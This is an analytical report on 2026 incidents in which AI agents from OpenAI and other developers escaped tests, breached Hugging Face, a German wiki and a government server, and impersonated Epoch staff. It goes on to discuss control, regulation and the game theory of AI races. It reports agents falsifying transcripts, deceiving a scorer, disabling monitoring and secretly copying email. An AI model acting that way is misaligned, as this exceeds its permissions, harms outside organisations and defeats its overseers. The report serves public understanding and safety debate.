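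Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its products or its customers' data. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

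Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, but OpenAI set its limits. They spent six days on the company's premises and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, mostly by having AI agents read them. OpenAI chose which dates they could investigate and could redact anything that wasn't public, although they say they disclosed any important redactions. They agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small falsifications by the agents. The investigation is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did that week, but not about how typical that week was.

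### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed part of the research system. The security team found that agents had gained administrator rights, took the damaged service offline and repaired the faults it knew about. The leaders of that response didn't grasp the importance of the messages, which other staff had seen in May. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

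Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and told law enforcement, but did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask if its data was safe. OpenAI's investigators did not look closely at their own agents until after another alert on 19 July. On 20 July the two companies found that they had been tracing the same stolen credentials, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

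The alert on 19 July came 11 days after the agents regained access to the internet and six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. OpenAI's staff needed about a day to connect the alert to the attack. They were quick once they knew what to look for, but they had learned very little from the earlier alerts.

### Incidents before and after July

Other OpenAI agents had been posting since mid-May on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that a group of researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there. OpenAI confirmed the episode in September, after Reuters reported it. The company said it had not disclosed the episode earlier because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after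 report exposed another incident*. TNW noted that OpenAI had not said publicly when it first knew about the episode. Researchers soon reported that the agents had reached at least 12 more websites, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026).

Australia began a forensic investigation after an OpenAI agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server, according to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September. A notification doesn't prove a break-in, so the number that suffered any damage is probably lower.

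On 30 July, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, reports that agents from Meta also escaped a test, and that in a separate study by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. The study is useful because the institute doesn't sell AI, but a company can't use a rate from one set of tests to predict how often its own agents will misbehave at work.

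In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). On 18 November, it disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, and OpenAI suspects that training meant to make models resist manipulation contributed to this behaviour.

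The other October case involved a different developer's model. Trajectory Labs, a research company, told agents never to give up on an impossible task: getting the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from a mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website, and some pretended to be Epoch employees. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents got back to the real one. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account, says that Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon but that Epoch couldn't confirm this. The instruction never to give up makes the case weaker evidence about ordinary use, although nobody had told the agents to hack or impersonate anyone.

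| Incident | When it happened | When the agents' operator or target noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | Unclear | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Posts on the German wiki | From mid-May | OpenAI hasn't given a date; outside researchers suggest June | Early September, from researchers and Reuters |
| Australian government websites | June | Unclear | By late September |
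| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 19–20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| Epoch AI's website | 20 October | Epoch, during the activity | By 16 November |
| Email scripts at OpenAI | A few weeks before 18 November | Unclear | 18 November, from OpenAI |

How soon the public learns of an incident seems to depend a good deal on whom the agents attack. Hugging Face's users learned of the July attack within days because the company had its own security staff and chose to disclose it. The public took more than three months to learn of the incident at a neglected wiki, which had no such staff.

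Some suspicions of rogue AI were unfounded. In November, technical failures hit Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, and the homeland security secretary passed on a contact's theory that superintelligence had caused them. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators and companies found causes such as a router installation and a software bug, and no evidence of malicious activity.

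### Alignment failure or negligence

In September, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, described two views of the incidents. AI safety researchers mostly see a failure of alignment that will get worse as agents become more capable and learn to hide their reasoning, while cybersecurity practitioners mostly see companies that neglected basic precautions.

OpenAI's own findings give the first camp a good deal of support. In a training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to find hidden files or probe the limits of its tools became more common, and training then reinforced them. OpenAI had also wanted a persistent model, but the one it got carried on when it should have stopped. Overseers may find it harder to catch the next such model. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) points out that the company itself described GPT-6 Astra, which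 it released in September, as "less monitorable".

These findings show that training can produce such behaviour, but the role of capability is less clear. The research model did far more of the damage than GPT-5.6 Sol, though the two were comparable in scale. This suggests that the kind of training mattered at least as much as capability, but each model's part in the attack also depended on how many agents OpenAI ran with it.

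The case for negligence rests on the warnings OpenAI received. It restarted dangerous tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over part of its research system. OpenAI also conceded in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, but the research agents ran without them. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes a statement in which Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge. The Anthropic and Epoch cases suggest this is true, but it is a poor defence because a whole industry can be careless.

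The two readings mostly explain different things. The training explains why the agents tried to break out, and the weak precautions explain why they succeeded. The readings disagree about the future. If the main problem was negligence, ordinary security work should make serious incidents rare even as models improve. If it was alignment, incidents should become more harmful even at companies that take security seriously.

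The record since July isn't long enough to settle this. After OpenAI tightened its security, one of its agents wrote the email scripts and others could still turn off monitoring, although its October report doesn't establish that they did so after the changes. So the tendency to overstep has persisted so far. Neither episode is known to have harmed an outsider, which could be due to better precautions or to luck.

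### How Narayanan and Kapoor combine the two readings

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the security practitioners that known methods would have prevented the July attack, and with the safety researchers that the problem isn't solved, because the methods have to improve as fast as the agents do. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also want funding for research on better methods of control, for turning existing research into tools that engineers can use, and for changing companies so that staff use them. They think an extra dollar would do more good if companies spent it on control than on alignment.

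Control can work whatever a model is trying to do, as with the wholesaler's invoices, but that doesn't make it the best use of the next dollar. OpenAI's investigation found that a specific fault in training had rewarded the behaviour that later caused the damage. Fixing that fault might cost less than building better sandboxes, and would also help where a sandbox isn't practical, such as when an agent has to use a customer's email.

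They now think they gave too little attention in their 2025 essay to risks that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also think they understated "jaggedness", the tendency of AI to be much better at some tasks than at others that look equally hard, and so underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking.

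The second of these concessions matters most for the product view. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to want control because uncontrolled AI is bad for business. OpenAI had a commercial reason not to attack another company, but it let the tests continue after the alert on 27 June. The September essay therefore places more emphasis on policy and on standards for how companies govern themselves.

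Narayanan and Kapoor think other parts of their theory have held up, especially their "continuity hypothesis". They expected dangerous behaviour to appear first in mild forms, so that society could react before it became serious. In their view, the agents misbehaved publicly when they were bad at covering their tracks and still far from able to cause serious harm.

Others who have studied the incidents are less reassured. In a September essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more advanced swarm could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, said at a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening and could easily spread to financial markets. Neither forecast has come true so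 far, but if Amodei is even roughly right, the incidents will not stay mild for long.

The evidence for the continuity hypothesis is also skewed towards incidents that left traces. The posts on the German wiki were public, yet outsiders didn't publish them until September. A group of agents that hid its messages better wouldn't be in the sample, so selection partly explains why the agents we caught were bad at hiding. Warnings also help only if somebody acts on them. OpenAI saw milder versions of the July behaviour in May and June, but its staff didn't recognise their importance. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves leave open whether the public reaction will change how companies behave.

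### Whether people could stop the agents

OpenAI did stop them. On 20 July it ended the ExploitGym runs, blocked the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and cut off most of the research system's internet access. By 23 July staff reported they had shut down all work with that family of research models, though on 29 July they found a copy they had missed. On 25 July OpenAI ended training and use of the model that had led the attack. It also delayed training runs for its frontier models. IT Brief UK reports that, in a different case, OpenAI halted internal access to a model that had taken unauthorised actions during long tasks, then restored restricted access after rebuilding parts of its monitoring.

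No account of these incidents describes operators trying and failing to shut a system down. This is evidence that people can control current systems, at least to the extent of ending a run. Companies also showed that they can pause training when they decide to, at some loss to themselves.

It was a fairly easy test, however, because the models ran on OpenAI's own computers even when their commands reached someone else's, so OpenAI could stop the agents by stopping the computers. The agents were also trying to fool a scorer and had no apparent interest in staying switched on. Blumenthal's letter says that they showed concern about being caught and that some planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys. Wijk and colleagues give a less dramatic account. In the cases they saw, agents tampered with their records to deceive the automated scorer rather than people, and the agents that sacrificed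 something gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group. The letter also covers the wiki, where researchers found that agents had used anonymity tools, so it is still unclear whether any of them were hiding from people.

Even in July, ending a run didn't undo its effects. Agents using another internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Staff therefore had to clean the system as well as stop whatever was running on it. They could do this because the machines were their own, and they couldn't have rebuilt a stranger's.

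The late discovery is stronger evidence against human control. An off switch helps only if someone knows there is a reason to use it, and for 11 days nobody at OpenAI knew. The October report that agents could disable monitoring is worrying for the same reason. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that definition, OpenAI lost control in July because it failed to direct or constrain the agents, and it regained control once it noticed the problem. The incidents suggest that people can stop today's agents, but they cast doubt on whether companies routinely know when they need to.

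### How authorities responded

Senator Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI on 9 September and gave it until 24 September to answer seven questions. He asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment, and he asked whether the company had withheld information from the outside investigators. A senator's letter can't by itself compel a company to answer, although it can embarrass the company.

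California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November, after Bonta's office served the company with an investigative subpoena in October. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, let agents enter other people's systems without permission and created a public nuisance. In California law, a public nuisance is a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled on the claims.

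The state also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted one violation for each of the roughly 80 times OpenAI has told the state it lost control of agents, the total would be about $200,000 per defendant, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The court could count many more violations, but an order to change OpenAI's testing would probably matter more to the company than the fine.

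The lawsuit, filed about four months after the attack, is good evidence that a government can act against an AI company under laws it already has. It is also evidence of political will, because Bonta sued a company in an industry that benefits the state's finances. California attracted $366 billion in venture capital linked to the industry in 2026, about half of it connected with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money has helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

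His office still depends on OpenAI for much of what it knows. The figure of 80 incidents came from the company, and the lawsuit alleges that nobody outside it knows the true extent of the violations. In November OpenAI began a pilot that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other groups access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems, but Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material, Inc. Russia reports. If a judge orders OpenAI to test its models more safely, somebody will have to check whether it has complied, and for now the company decides how much outsiders can see.

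## Whether AI development can be slowed or redirected

California's lawsuit assumes that a court can still change how OpenAI develops its models. People who call AI development inevitable doubt that such efforts will matter much in the end, but for different reasons. Some think technology follows its own course. Some expect a rival to build whatever one company or country gives up, and others believe laws always come too late. Each reason has to be judged on different evidence, and rejecting one does not refute the others.

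### Whether technology follows its own course

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own internal logic and society must adapt to it. William Dally of Nvidia came close to this view when he told a Senate hearing that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", since anyone can read the published algorithms and send software anywhere. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which analyses the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses often described future development as unstoppable too. Dally's point is a good one about software that already exists, but much weaker about the next frontier model, which costs billions of dollars to train.

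The political theorist Langdon Winner criticised determinism in his 1977 book *Autonomous Technology* and his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* He thought people feel that technology is out of control largely because they pay little attention to the decisions that shape it. One of his examples is a tomato-harvesting machine that researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It was expensive and suited large farms, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Although nobody had plotted against the small growers, a public university had chosen what to research, and plant breeders had developed tougher tomatoes to survive the machine.

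Winner argued that people have the most freedom to steer a technology when they first introduce it, and that their early choices then become fixed in equipment, investment and habit. His argument therefore gives little support for waiting to steer a technology.

Determinists can point out that people have often invented the same thing independently at about the same time, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. This suggests that once the ingredients exist, somebody will probably combine them. It doesn't settle when, on what scale, or what others will let them do with the result. Fast Company Middle East gives the example of smartphones, which seemed a fixed part of teenage life until American school districts began to ban them. The bans changed how children used phones, but they didn't stop companies from making them.

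*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds determinism on both sides of the AI debate. It describes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as fatalistic about catastrophe and the investor Marc Andreessen as fatalistic about markets, which he expects to bring prosperity if governments don't interfere. "Fatalistic" is a poor description of the institute, which campaigns for governments to halt AI development and so must think a halt is possible.

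Some people who build AI also reject the idea that its course is inevitable. Common Dreams reports that in late 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is bound to come and that the only question is how to develop it safely. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, replied that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down. An executive's belief that development could go differently may have little effect if he expects his competitors to carry on.

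### Whether law always comes too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. AI companies' supply contracts are an example. Hardly anyone would have noticed a limit on the size of training runs in 2023, but in 2026 such a limit would threaten hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments.

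The Collingridge dilemma makes regulation hard, but Collingridge offered it as a reason to keep decisions correctable. A government that can't predict which harms will appear can still prefer options that are easy to reverse and watch for early signs of trouble. By that standard, selling access to a model is better than publishing its weights, because a company can withdraw access later.

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls the gap between technical and legal change the pacing problem. In a 2011 book he co-edited, he attributes it to laws written as if technology will stay much the same, and to legislatures, agencies and courts that have become slower. Both causes have remedies. For instance, Congress can give an agency the power to update technical rules, or write a law that expires unless legislators renew it.

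The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, with rules for particular uses, such as hiring and policing, but none for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators added duties for those models. The act entered into force in August 2024, about 20 months after ChatGPT's release. Companies released new models much faster than that, but the act still came in time to apply to the companies that still lead the field.

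*How the State Built This AI Moment* (Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm, The New Atlantis, 2023) argues that it is wrong to see law as chasing technology. Governments paid for much early AI research, gave tax breaks to AI companies and wrote national strategies to speed up adoption. General-purpose models were missing from the European proposal partly because large technology companies had lobbied to keep them out. If governments helped set the pace of AI development, they can't treat it as beyond their control.

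This correction is fair, but it exaggerates how much governments control the current pace of AI development through spending. Doezema and Frahm mention $140 million that the US National Science Foundation announced in 2023 for seven AI research institutes. Anthropic spent about that much on computing every three days in the first half of 2026. Governments now influence frontier AI more through what they permit, such as chip exports and data centres, than through research grants.

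Narayanan and Kapoor accept that slow regulation is a problem even if AI spreads no faster than earlier technologies. They also note in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that US state legislatures considered about 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens. The number of bills is little evidence of how well they work, but it shows that Congress is not the only source of AI law. Of the three reasons for thinking AI development is inevitable, the slowness of law has the most everyday evidence and also the most remedies.

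### The race as a game

Treating the race as a game between two players, who could be companies or countries, shows what the argument about rivals assumes. Each player either holds back or races. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters at this stage.

A player does better by racing, whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, racing yields 4 instead of 3, and if the rival races, it yields 1 instead of 0. Game theorists say that racing *dominates* holding back. Both players therefore race and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people who say "if we don't build it, China will" usually have something like it in mind.

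Now suppose that any racing, whether by one player or both, carries a probability p of a disaster that leaves each player with −10 in place of those payoffs. Racing alone now pays

$$4(1-p) - 10p = 4 - 14p$$

If a rival holds back, the payoff for holding back too is 3. This is better than racing if p, the probability that racing causes disaster, is more than 1/14, or about 7%. But if the rival races, the disaster may happen anyway. The payoff is then 1 − 11p for racing and −10p for holding back, so racing is still better by 1 − p.

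| What the two players do | Payoff to the first player, no risk of disaster | Payoff with a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| First races, second holds back | 4 | 2.6 |
| First holds back, second races | 0 | −1 |
| Both race | 1 | −0.1 |

With a 10% risk, two outcomes are stable. If both players hold back, neither gains by starting to race, and if both race, neither gains by stopping alone. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects of the other. Let q be the probability, in one player's estimation, that the rival will hold back. Holding back is the better choice if

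$$q > \frac{1-p}{13p}$$

At a 10% risk of disaster, a player will hold back only if at least 69% confident that the rival is doing the same. At a 20% risk, 31% confidence is enough. At a 5% risk, the player would race even against a rival who was certain to hold back.

This is why verification matters so much. In the riskless version, proof that the rival is holding back only tells a player that it can win by racing. Above the 7% threshold, the same proof gives it a reason to hold back. The inspections needn't be perfect either. If they left a one-in-five chance that the rival was racing in secret, a player facing a 10% risk would still do better to hold back. (What a treaty would have to limit and inspect is a separate matter.)

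Mutual restraint also requires both governments to believe in the danger. If China's leaders thought the risk was 20% and America's thought it was 2%, America would race, and China, knowing this, would race too. Evidence about whether people can control advanced AI therefore affects whether governments can restrain one another. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models when self-interest favours a moratorium, argues that governments, researchers and the public increasingly see uncontrolled AI as costly, and that this leaves more room for cooperation.

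The result depends on the numbers. If each player lost 100 instead of 10 in a disaster, the threshold would be about 1%. Racing is the best response to a rival who races only because a second racer adds no danger in this game. If one racer created a 10% risk and two created a 20% risk, racing against a racer would yield −1.2 on average and holding back would yield −1, so holding back alone would be sensible. Anyone who argues that unilateral restraint is pointless is assuming that the rival's programme is already about as dangerous as both programmes together.

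Real races last longer than one move, so a country that catches its rival cheating can start racing again. That threat discourages cheating even without any risk of disaster, but it only works if the country finds out before the cheater has gained an irreversible lead. People who expect superintelligence to give its owner such a lead have reason to worry about small delays in detection.

### Safety races inside one country

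A government can end a race between companies by changing the payoffs. In the riskless game, a fine of more than 1 for racing would make holding back each company's better choice whatever its rival did. Companies that privately want to slow down might welcome the fine if it also applied to their competitors.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that in most AI races companies compete by neglecting safety, and that ordinary regulation can fix this. They list earlier cases, including garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and aviation. Companies in these industries could leave customers, workers or bystanders to bear the cost of accidents, and customers couldn't easily tell a safe product from a dangerous one. Once governments made companies bear the cost, through inspections, liability or compulsory labels, they lost the incentive to neglect safety. The first attempt at regulation may fail,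 however. Congress passed a weak law on steamboat boilers in 1838 and didn't pass a stronger one, with federal inspectors, until 1852.

No one can fine a country for allowing unsafe AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments don't need that threat, because accidents mostly hurt the country that allowed them. They compare AI with nuclear power. States raced to build nuclear weapons but not to build unsafe power stations, because a government that tolerated a dangerous reactor endangered its own citizens first. They found no sign that the United States or China was rushing to adopt AI carelessly, despite their politicians' talk of a race.

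Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns the use of AI and excludes military systems, as they acknowledge. It doesn't fit the development of frontier models very well. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in 2026 got into an Australian government server, so some of the harm fell on a country that had no say over the tests. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that governments talk about winning mainly when discussing who builds the best models.

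Talk of an AI race can affect domestic law even if no race is under way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI companies invoke national security to justify giving up regulation. For example, when Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing, he said America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by saddling developers "with European-style regulations". But many rules barely slow a company down. A requirement to report serious incidents costs little compared with a training run, and a country can impose one and keep its lead.

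### What made restraint work before

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments, which moved genes between organisms. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the risk, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules based on this approach in 1976, and relaxed them as evidence accumulated that the dangers were smaller than feared.

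The Asilomar pause on recombinant DNA research was short, few companies had money at stake, and the agency that wrote the rules also funded much of the research. Most of these conditions no longer hold for AI. In 2023 an open letter that quoted the Asilomar AI Principles asked developers to pause work for six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4. It drew some 30,000 signatures, according to The New Atlantis, but the leading companies didn't pause. They had no equivalent of the weakened bacteria that let biologists continue safely, and nobody who could withdraw their funding had asked them to stop.

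Dozens of countries banned human reproductive cloning after scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and no one has credibly reported the birth of a cloned baby since. Public revulsion supported the bans, and there was little pressure against them because cloning was unreliable (Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts), few people wanted it, and it brought countries no wealth or military power. Advanced AI has hundreds of millions of users and could bring both wealth and power. Cloning shows that people can decline to use a feasible technology, but it is a poor guide to how they behave when declining means giving up those benefits.

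Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators and spray cans until scientists found that the chemicals destroyed the ozone layer. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to cut production, and every country eventually joined. Only a few companies made the chemicals, and they were close to having substitutes. The agreement restricted trade with countries outside it, and richer members paid to help poorer ones comply. Cheating could also be detected from traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had risen. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

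AI also has few leading developers, and they depend on chips that few companies can make, so trade restrictions could work in a similar way. But a hidden training run leaves nothing in the atmosphere to detect. Companies could perhaps build narrower systems instead of a general superintelligence, although a government that expected superintelligence to bring military dominance wouldn't see the two as equivalent.

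Restraint on nuclear weapons came after the arms race had started. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. Enriching uranium takes large, specialised plants that inspectors can visit, and satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union count each other's missile silos. American promises of protection also made nuclear weapons less attractive to allies such as Germany and Japan. India, Pakistan and North Korea still built nuclear weapons when they thought their security required it.

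American scientists started work on the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 they had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the project continued. Some writers suspect a similar mistake about AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several of them, including Garrison Lovely, who wrote that American China hawks were "manufacturing" the race. If China isn't trying to build superintelligence, an American programme meant to forestall it could give China a reason to start.

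Nuclear power slowed without a treaty to limit it. Accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 frightened the public, new rules and delays made reactors expensive, and investors lost interest. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France got most of its electricity from nuclear power. So democracies can slow a useful technology through ordinary politics, and neighbouring countries can choose differently. Slowing a technology can also be a mistake, since some countries burned more coal as a result. AI is subject to local politics too, because data centres need land, water and electricity, and the people who live near them can vote. But a company that loses a data centre permit in one place can build elsewhere and sell to the same customers.

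These cases contradict the idea that people always build and use whatever they can. They fit the game quite well, though five cases can't prove much. Restraint came easily where there was little to gain from racing ahead alone, as with cloning, and where people could detect cheating or replace the technology, as with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Frontier AI has few suppliers, which favours restraint, but the potential gains look large and cheating may be hard to detect. In those respects it is uncomfortably similar to nuclear weapons, which governments did a good deal to restrain, but only after building them.

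### What the United States and China did in 2026

President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to start a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council an "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the agreement isn't specifically about superintelligence in the usual sense. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but kept using its own.

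Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more details of the plans in November. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said that the two countries were establishing the direct channel.

A hotline needs rules about when to use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental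 cyberattack that closes a hospital. OpenAI took days to connect its own agents with the July attack, so a hotline would have gone unused for most of that time unless the company had noticed sooner.

Through the channel, each government would hear about the other's accidents, which could persuade both that the risk of disaster is higher than they thought. In the game, that might move them above the threshold at which mutual restraint makes sense. But neither government would learn from the channel whether the other was still racing. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the summit may already have produced close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

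Other evidence from 2026 is also mixed. Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share America's lead, VOA reports, yet his Commerce Department has approved sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers. A government that believed it was in a race for world dominance would be unlikely to do that unless it had other reasons, such as revenue for American chipmakers. Neither the United States nor China has offered to limit training. Both governments have accepted that they share some dangers, which is an early condition for restraint, but so far they have agreed only to exchange information.

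In a 2026 column reprinted in The Irish Times, the Financial Times columnist Martin Wolf concluded that AI is definitely dangerous and that governments should certainly try to regulate it, but that they will probably fail. He would like the United States and China to agree on a sort of disarmament treaty. He is pessimistic mostly because of the speed at which technologists are moving and the two races that Niall Ferguson describes, one among companies and the other between states. He sees some hope in the public's fear of disruption, which might give politicians room to act.

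Trying to agree on restraint is reasonable even if the attempt will probably fail. In the game with a 10% risk, moving from mutual racing to mutual restraint is worth 3.1 to each player, so even a one-in-five chance of success is worth about 0.6. The attempt is worthwhile if failure would do little harm, as with talks that leave both countries free to continue development. It could be a mistake if one country stopped first and hoped that the other would follow. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up and wants a temporary global pause, told Common Dreams that "giving up on international policy prematurely is a loser attitude". His point about timing is stronger because governments have barely begun to negotiate.

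### Does calling AI unstoppable reduce support for regulation?

Kendall-Taylor claims in an op-ed in The Contrarian that talk of an unstoppable technology undermines the demand to regulate it. The FrameWorks Institute's guide *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (August 2026) likewise advises campaigners to emphasise the people who design and use AI rather than lead with stories of a force beyond human control.

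The research behind this advice, reported in FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), involved 8,255 Americans. Of these, 7,867 took part in three online survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. The others took part in interviews, a pilot survey and six focus groups of six people each. For the experiments, a survey company recruited volunteers from its panels to match the population on age, sex, race, income, education and party. Each person either read a short message about AI for at least 30 seconds or read nothing, and then answered the same questions as everyone else. The researchers converted the answers to 100-point scales.

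Some messages changed what people believed about AI. Two versions of a message about the people involved in AI at every stage reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4.4% and 6.2%, compared with people who read nothing, though one of these effects met only a looser standard of statistical significance than usual. Describing AI as an "echo" of powerful people's biases increased agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5%, but the same comparison without the mention of power had no clear effect. Describing AI as an amplifier of bias reduced agreement that AI is unbiased by 4.0%.

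These effects are modest and fairly unsurprising, since a person who has just read that AI depends on people is more likely to agree that it does. The control group read no message, so it is hard to tell whether the particular wording mattered or whether reading almost anything about AI would have had a similar effect. Some results may also be due to chance. The three experiments tested 32 messages against at least five sets of questions, which makes at least 160 comparisons. Even if none of the messages had any effect, about eight in 160 comparisons would look significant.

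The more serious difficulty for the claim about unstoppable AI is that none of the messages in the experiments described AI as unstoppable. The researchers did ask whether people supported policies such as independent audits and the right to sue AI companies, and whether they thought society or government could reduce bias in AI. But the charts in the FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement cover only beliefs about bias and about AI's need for humans, and show no effect on support for policies. The August guide nevertheless tells campaigners that talking about power increases support for regulation.

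In interviews and focus groups, participants who had expected AI to "take over" began to talk about it as something people could control after hearing that it has no consciousness. Some of those who heard AI compared to an amplifier suggested more government regulation. This is useful evidence about how people reason, but the groups were small and there was no control group. Most of the research also took place before AI agents had broken into computers, so a reassuring message might be less effective now. It might also be less justified, since reducing fear of a takeover is an improvement only if the fear is misplaced.

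Despair about controlling AI often comes with a warning of danger, and the warning may increase support for regulation. Senator Sanders says we can't control AI and also demands a ban on superintelligence, which doesn't seem to discourage his supporters.

Public concern about AI has grown. In a Gallup poll cited by The Contrarian, 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 said AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. The Institute for Family Studies surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* and found them worried about AI's future, but much of the sample came from six states, five of them Republican.

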